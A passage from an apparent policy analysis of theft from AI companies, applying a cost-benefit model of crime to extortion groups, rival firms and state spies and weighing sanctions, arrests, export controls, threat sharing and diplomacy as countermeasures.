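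CrowdStrike also attributes more than 58% of state-sponsored targeted intrusions against the sector to China-linked groups, and 47% of state-sponsored hands-on-keyboard operations to one North Korean group. The two percentages are shares of different totals.

The North Korean group is an exception to the table. Its members use false identities to get remote jobs at technology companies, and the income goes to the North Korean government. They work for a state but mainly want money. They are patient, since an employee earns more by staying longer. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, these workers went undetected for a median of 122 days, the same as for espionage, compared with 14 days across all cases.

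Some non-state thieves are patient as well. Linwei Ding copied Google's files for almost a year, and an insider with a salary and a valid badge has little reason to hurry. Criminal groups that break in from outside have become faster. One group often gains entry and passes the access to another, which steals the data or demands a ransom. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. A company therefore has to treat minor alerts as urgent to stop criminal groups, and keep its records for more than a year to trace spies.

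In 44% of Mandiant's ransomware cases, the attackers told the victim about the break-in. Ransomware attackers have to reveal themselves to get paid. A rival company hides for as long as it can because a lawsuit could cost it more than it gained, and a spy hides because discovery would end the spy's access.

Publication of a stolen training method may hurt a company's business more than espionage does. When a state steals the method, the company may face only one new group of well-supplied competitors. If an extortion group publishes it because nobody will buy it, every competitor can read it. A government may still worry more about theft by a state, which has the chips and engineers to turn the method into military technology.

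### When theft pays

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that people commit crimes when the expected gain exceeds the expected cost. Applied to theft from AI companies, his idea gives a simple condition:

$$pV > C + qL$$

Here *p* is the chance of success, *V* is the value of the stolen material to the thief, *C* is the cost of the attempt, *q* is the chance of punishment, and *L* is the loss if punished. The thief decides based on their own estimates of these quantities rather than the true figures.

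Three of the figures below come from real cases or published estimates: the $25,000 a seller asked for Mistral's code, the roughly $245 million Uber paid to settle with Waymo, and RAND's estimate of a $10 million budget for an operation by a capable state-backed group. The rest are illustrative.

| | Extortion group | American rival firm | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success (*p*) | 20% | 50% | 20% |
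| Value to the thief (*V*) | $25,000 | $100 million | $500 million |
| Expected gain (*pV*) | $5,000 | $50 million | $100 million |
| Cost of the attempt (*C*) | $500 | $2 million | $10 million |
| Chance of punishment (*q*) | 0.5% | 10% | 50% |
| Loss if punished (*L*) | $500,000 | $245 million | $50 million |
| Expected cost (*C* + *qL*) | $3,000 | $26.5 million | $35 million |
| Theft stops paying when *q* exceeds | 0.9% | About 20% | Never; it pays even at 100% |

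The extortion group succeeds only if it gets the files and is paid. The loss figure represents five years in prison, valued at $100,000 a year. SOCRadar's *TeamPCP Arrests* (2026) gives the highest maximum sentence in the Australian case as 20 years, for dealing with the proceeds of crime. The profit from one theft is so small that even a 1% chance of prison would outweigh it.

But such a group rarely steals only once. Forty similar thefts would cost $20,000 and bring in an expected $200,000, and they would be profitable as long as the chance of punishment for the whole campaign stayed below 36%. Poisoned software suits this kind of thief because one operation can reach thousands of victims.

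The rival firm has far more to gain, but also has assets that a court can take. If the chance of losing a lawsuit rose from 10% to 30%, its expected cost would be $75.5 million and the theft would no longer pay. The judge's reading of trade secret law in xAI's case against OpenAI lowers that chance, because it makes liability harder to prove. A company with few American assets might lose only $10 million, so the same theft would pay even if punishment were certain.

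On these figures, punishment can't make the state's theft unprofitable, because even certain exposure would cost the state $60 million, less than its expected gain of $100 million. Better security could make it unprofitable if the victim cut the chance of success from 20% to below 7%. The $500 million is only a stand-in for what a government would be willing to spend, because military advantage has no market price.

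### Hobbyists, cheap attacks and thieves beyond the law

The model works badly for people who don't steal for money. The forum members who got into Mythos Preview built simple websites with it. TeamPCP's alleged leader told KrebsOnSecurity that "blackhatting is fun" and that he had never done it for money or fame. If he earned only about $20,000, a 4% chance of losing $500,000 would have meant an expected loss as large as his gain. If *V* included the value of fun and friendship, the model would fit any theft after the event but predict very little.

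Other measures may work better on such people. At the press conference about the arrests, a police commander described an Australian programme that brings young people at risk of committing computer crimes together with their parents and teachers (transcript on ramimac.me). It sets boundaries and shows the young people legal jobs that use the same skills. TeamPCP's alleged leader said employers wouldn't consider someone without qualifications. He is facing prison and this is a convenient excuse, but the programme is meant to solve the problem he described.

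AI also makes some attacks so cheap that *C* hardly matters. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes the profit-seeking attacker whose agents worked without an operator. If an attacker spends $1 on each of 10,000 organisations, gets into one in a thousand and makes $5,000 from each success, the campaign costs $10,000 and brings in $50,000. Even if every organisation halved its chance of being breached, the attacker would still make a profit. Defenders would also have to reduce the value of what the attacker finds, for example by using keys that expire within an hour.

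States also benefit when attacks become easier. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude for espionage, making thousands of requests at its peak. According to Fortune (2025), the company said the barriers to sophisticated attacks had "dropped substantially", though Claude sometimes produced made-up passwords or presented public information as secret. On 4 December 2026 the *New York Times* reported that suspected Chinese hackers had used an AI tool called Artex to enter sensitive CIA and FBI networks, according to The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*. The tool lets its users attack many organisations in quick succession.

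Inexperienced attackers with powerful tools may also misjudge their own risk, and a higher chance of arrest does little to deter people who don't consider it. Charlie Eriksen, the Aikido researcher who followed TeamPCP, told KrebsOnSecurity that AI lets people operate on a large scale before they have learned to be careful. They leave evidence and take risks that a professional gang or a spy would avoid.

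Finally, some thieves live beyond the reach of any court that would punish them. For them, *qL* is close to zero, so theft is profitable whenever the expected gain exceeds the cost of the attempt. Better security still works against them, and so do sanctions if they have money or business abroad.

The model also leaves out the victim's loss. Australian police put the repair costs of TeamPCP's victims in the hundreds of millions of dollars, far more than anyone has accused the group of earning. Preventing a theft can therefore justify a lot of public spending even when the thief would barely profit from it.

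### Policies that work on profit-seekers

Each policy changes at least one term in the model.

| Policy | What it changes | Where it works poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Civil suits | Raise *q* and *L*; a ban on using the secret lowers *V* | Unidentified thieves, or those with no assets within reach |
| Sanctions on beneficiaries | Raise *L* and make it harder to profit from the theft | Companies that do all their business at home |
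| Customer checks | Raise *C* and lower *p* for copying and resale | Break-ins and departing employees |
| Threat sharing | Lowers *p* and raises *q* | Methods that no victim has noticed |
| Arrests | Raise *q* and *L* | Suspects in countries that won't cooperate |
| Basic security | Lowers *p* and raises *C* | Insiders and attackers who know of secret flaws |
| Export controls | Lower *V* by limiting the chips that can run a stolen model | Thieves who want cash or training methods |
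| Counter-intelligence | Lowers *p* and raises *C* for spies | Cheap, untargeted crime |
| Diplomacy | Raises *L* for a government | Criminals whom no government controls |

Civil suits have changed what companies do even before a court decides who was right. OpenAI withdrew Xuechen Li's job offer after xAI obtained an order against him, and later agreed not to use the secrets in dispute with Apple while that case continues. Both steps had drawbacks for OpenAI, but it had a reputation and a business in the United States to protect. Microsoft's suit against Storm-2139 frightened people who had less to lose, but it is harder to tell whether they stopped.

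Sanctions can change how a criminal group operates without stopping it. The US Treasury sanctioned the Russian gang Evil Corp in December 2019, which made it illegal for American victims to pay the group a ransom. Mandiant reported in 2022 that hackers linked to the gang had switched to LockBit, a ransomware program that many other criminals used, apparently to hide their identity so that victims would still pay. The sanctions evidently threatened the hackers' income, but switching software was an easy way to evade them.

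A company has more trouble changing its name than a criminal group does, because it needs investors, staff and customers. This is one reason to sanction whoever profits from stolen technology, as the State Department did with Ding's company and the investor MiraclePlus. Those sanctions date from October 2026, so it is too early to tell whether Chinese investors have started questioning founders more closely.

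Customer checks and other limits on misuse have produced the clearest measured change among the AI cases. Anthropic reported a 90% to 99% fall in the amount of data that copiers harvested. Zhipu's earlier switch to less protected models suggests that some copying may move elsewhere, so the industry gains more if several companies raise *C* together.

There is good evidence that threat sharing also helps police catch thieves. The Australian commander said that tips from security companies had "proved crucial" to the TeamPCP investigation. Those companies could see the same malware at many victims, while each victim saw only its own break-in. Whether sharing also deters other thieves depends on how many hear about the arrests and think they could be next.

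Ransomware offers better evidence that police action can reduce criminals' income. In February 2024, British, American and other police forces seized LockBit's websites and published information about its members. The research company Chainalysis found that payments to LockBit fell by about 79% in the second half of that year. Payments to all ransomware groups fell by 35% over the year, though victims were also becoming less willing to pay. Police had not arrested LockBit's alleged leader, a Russian, so they reduced LockBit's income mainly by damaging its equipment and reputation.

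In August 2026 the Trump administration announced that it would recruit private companies to hack cybercriminals (Uren, 2026, *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting*). Uren suggests targeting the Russian-speaking gang Qilin, because on 1 September it briefly published data that it claimed to have stolen from an American law enforcement agency. The policy could impose losses on criminals whom police can't arrest, but it also risks mistakes, because criminals often work from innocent people's computers.

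Ordinary security remains the most dependable measure. When Microsoft cancelled the stolen keys that Storm-2139 was using, the group had to stop using them, whether or not the law deterred its members. Mandiant attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions in 2025 to basic human and organisational failures. Modest precautions may be enough to deter attackers seeking profit, who can usually find an easier victim, but a spy who needs one particular company's secrets will keep trying.

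### Policies aimed at states

Export controls are the main American policy for limiting what the Chinese government can do with AI. They can make stolen weights less useful, because a thief needs chips to run a model for many users, but they can also make stolen training methods more valuable, especially methods that reduce the computing needed. CrowdStrike argues that China-linked groups steal AI capabilities because China can't build them fast enough. If so, tighter controls could increase the incentive to spy.

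The people who break export controls are often private smugglers, such as those in the Department of Justice's Operation Gatekeeper case, so enforcing the controls requires the same arrests and customer checks as policies against other profit-seekers. The higher price of smuggled servers in China suggests that the controls make chips harder to get, but it doesn't show whether they have made Chinese intelligence services more or less likely to steal models.

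Counter-intelligence means finding and obstructing spies. It includes checking employees whom a foreign service might recruit, watching for covert intrusions and disabling the equipment spies use. In August 2026 the American government seized the web addresses behind two Chinese hacking tools, QScan and QTRouter. QScan searched for vulnerable computers, and QTRouter sent the attackers' traffic through other people's hacked devices to hide its origin.

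Such seizures set a state back, but it can usually rebuild. Uren counts three Chinese networks of hacked devices that the United States has disrupted since December 2023. After the first disruption, a related network more than doubled in size. One of the three had operated for more than four years. Disruption has not persuaded the Chinese government to stop, but it may still be worth the effort if it interrupts an operation at an important moment or forces spies to spend time on repairs.

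Diplomacy has a more encouraging precedent, though a mixed one. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. The security company FireEye found in 2016 that successful break-ins by China-based groups had fallen from more than 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than ten. Much of that fall came before the agreement, starting in mid-2014, soon after the United States indicted five Chinese military officers and while Xi was reorganising the armed forces. In 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, accused China of breaking the agreement.

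These events suggest that a government may restrain its hackers, at least for a while, when it has something to gain. They don't show how much of the change came from diplomacy. A similar agreement on AI would be harder to reach because both governments now treat AI as a military technology, and the 2015 agreement covered only commercial theft.

### Does defence against states also stop criminals?

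Someone who fears state espionage most could argue that AI companies should build their defenses for that threat, because those defenses would also cover lesser ones. RAND's security levels are cumulative, so a company that could protect its weights from most state operations would also have the measures RAND recommends against gangs and insiders. Many precautions work against all kinds of attackers. For example, OpenAI's rule against installing newly published software would have blocked both the suspected North Korean attack and TeamPCP's. A company that prepares only for criminals may also have to rebuild its systems later, at greater cost.

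The argument assumes a level of protection that AI companies don't yet have. According to The Jerusalem Post, the *Financial Times* reported on 4 December 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI were at or just below RAND's Security Level 3, citing two people familiar with the matter. If the report is right, the leading companies have at best just reached the standard for non-state attackers, not the two levels above it, so they can't yet rely on state-level defences to stop criminals.

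RAND's levels also cover only weight theft. RAND left API misuse out of its study, and noted that an engineer can leave with a model's architecture in his head. Isolating the weights would have done nothing to stop the distillation campaigns, in which customers used Claude through its normal service, or Li's presentation in a job interview. It also would not have protected the instructions that AI companies sent to Mercor.

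Some crimes call for measures that spying does not. Mandiant reports that ransomware groups now destroy backups and the systems that control user accounts, so that victims must pay or rebuild. A spy who wanted continued access would usually avoid such damage. Companies need backups that intruders can't reach in order to recover from ransomware, but these backups don't protect secrets. Keeping records for more than a year helps to trace spies but won't stop a gang that passes on access in 22 seconds.

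A frontier company might be able to afford isolated networks and constant checks on its staff, but a small supplier that holds several AI companies' keys or training instructions probably can't. Criminals have repeatedly targeted such suppliers. Money spent on cancelling old keys and limiting access at a hundred suppliers may prevent more theft than the same sum spent on another layer of security around one company's weights.

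The case for state-level protection is strong for model weights, because one theft could be irreversible, but weak for keys, customer accounts, suppliers and know-how. Defences against criminals can also improve protection against states. Eriksen argues that TeamPCP's worm helped software security because GitHub and similar services responded with new safeguards. Those safeguards obstruct any attacker who uses the same route, including a state.

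### Contractors, and companies a government knows about

Private companies make money by carrying out some of China's state espionage. According to The Record's *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools used against Federal Reserve*, Nanjing Xinjiuwei Network Technology Company ran QScan and QTRouter, mainly for China's Ministry of State Security and its armed forces. The victims included the US Senate and NASA. A Beijing company, Integrity Technology Group, employed the hackers behind a network of more than 200,000 infected devices, according to the Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet Used by People’s Republic of China*.

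i-Soon, a Chinese hacking company, is a more difficult case. In March 2025 the Justice Department announced charges against eight of its employees and two police officers. According to the indictment, i-Soon sometimes hacked people whom Chinese security agencies had chosen. At other times it broke in on its own initiative and then looked for a buyer, offering stolen data to at least 43 police and intelligence bureaus. It charged them about $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox. The defendants were still at large when the department announced the charges, and no court has tested them.

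If a non-state actor is one that doesn't act on a government's orders, i-Soon was one only some of the time, because it worked both as a state contractor and as a criminal business. Some Chinese hackers outside the company worked in a similar way. The Justice Department says two of them, Yin Kecheng and Zhou Shuai, stole from American technology companies, defence contractors and universities for profit, and that only some of their customers had links to the Chinese government. In an older case, it accused two hackers of working both for their own gain and for the Ministry of State Security.

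One could argue that the distinction between state and non-state threats is no longer useful. The victim suffers the same loss whoever paid the hacker, and often can't find out who did. A government that buys stolen data without asking where it came from gets the benefits of espionage and can deny having ordered it. Chinese law also requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work, so officials could ask a private company for anything it had copied from an American model. By this argument, the main difference between MiniMax and an intelligence service is that the state would get the material later from MiniMax.

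That goes too far, because a government's ability to ask for something doesn't show that it has asked. The distillation campaigns also exposed Chinese users' sensitive data to an American company, which fits commercial copying better than a state operation. A company's relationship with its government also affects which policies can work. A company that copies models for commercial reasons may stop if it loses investors, suppliers or foreign customers, but a government that ordered the copying could make up those losses.

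A government that buys from private hackers also raises what they can earn from theft. A seller asked $25,000 for about 450 of Mistral's repositories, while i-Soon could earn more than that from a single inbox, according to the Justice Department. If a state offered $1 million for similar code from a frontier company, the extortion group's expected gain in the earlier example would rise from $5,000 to $200,000, and the theft would remain worthwhile until the chance of punishment reached about 40%. A state can therefore increase criminal theft by being known as a buyer, even if it never orders a theft.

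Arresting or sanctioning one contractor does little to reduce intelligence agencies' demand for hacking services. A China specialist told Reuters that the number of companies selling specialised hacking services had "exploded" over the past decade, according to Semafor's *US blames Chinese company for NASA, DOJ hacks* (2026). Their customers can turn to a competitor. But contractors have weaknesses that an intelligence agency lacks, since they need revenue, websites and employees who may want to travel. Sanctions and criminal charges can make the work less attractive, even if they don't stop the agencies from buying.

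It is more useful to ask what a government did in a particular operation than to label the attacker.

| The government's role | Example | Policies likely to have most effect |
|---|---|---|
| It ordered the theft | Some of i-Soon's alleged hacking | Counter-intelligence, state-level security, diplomacy |
| It bought what private hackers had stolen | i-Soon's alleged speculative hacking | Sanctions and charges against the sellers, diplomatic pressure on the buyer |
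| It knew and did nothing | The American agencies' allegation about six Chinese AI companies | Customer checks and sanctions on the companies, diplomacy |
| It had no known part | TeamPCP | Arrests, threat sharing, basic security |

A government's role in copying AI models is often uncertain. eWeek's *CrowdStrike Report Flags China-Linked Espionage Risk to AI IP* (2026) describes the foreign entities accused in the White House's April 2026 memo on distillation as "principally based in China". This description identifies where the copiers are, but not whom they work for. Officials can impose customer checks or sanction a company that profited from the copying even if they don't know whether a government was involved. They need to be more certain before they accuse a government, since a false accusation could provoke retaliation and make that government less willing to restrain its companies.

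The wording of the 2015 agreement offers one possible test. It covered theft that a government "knowingly" supported, which requires more than being aware of the theft but less than ordering it. A government that bought data from a hacker who had obviously stolen it would meet that test. A government that read newspaper reports about a company's false accounts and left the company alone probably would not. It would have a harder time denying support if it kept funding the company's model after clear evidence of copying.
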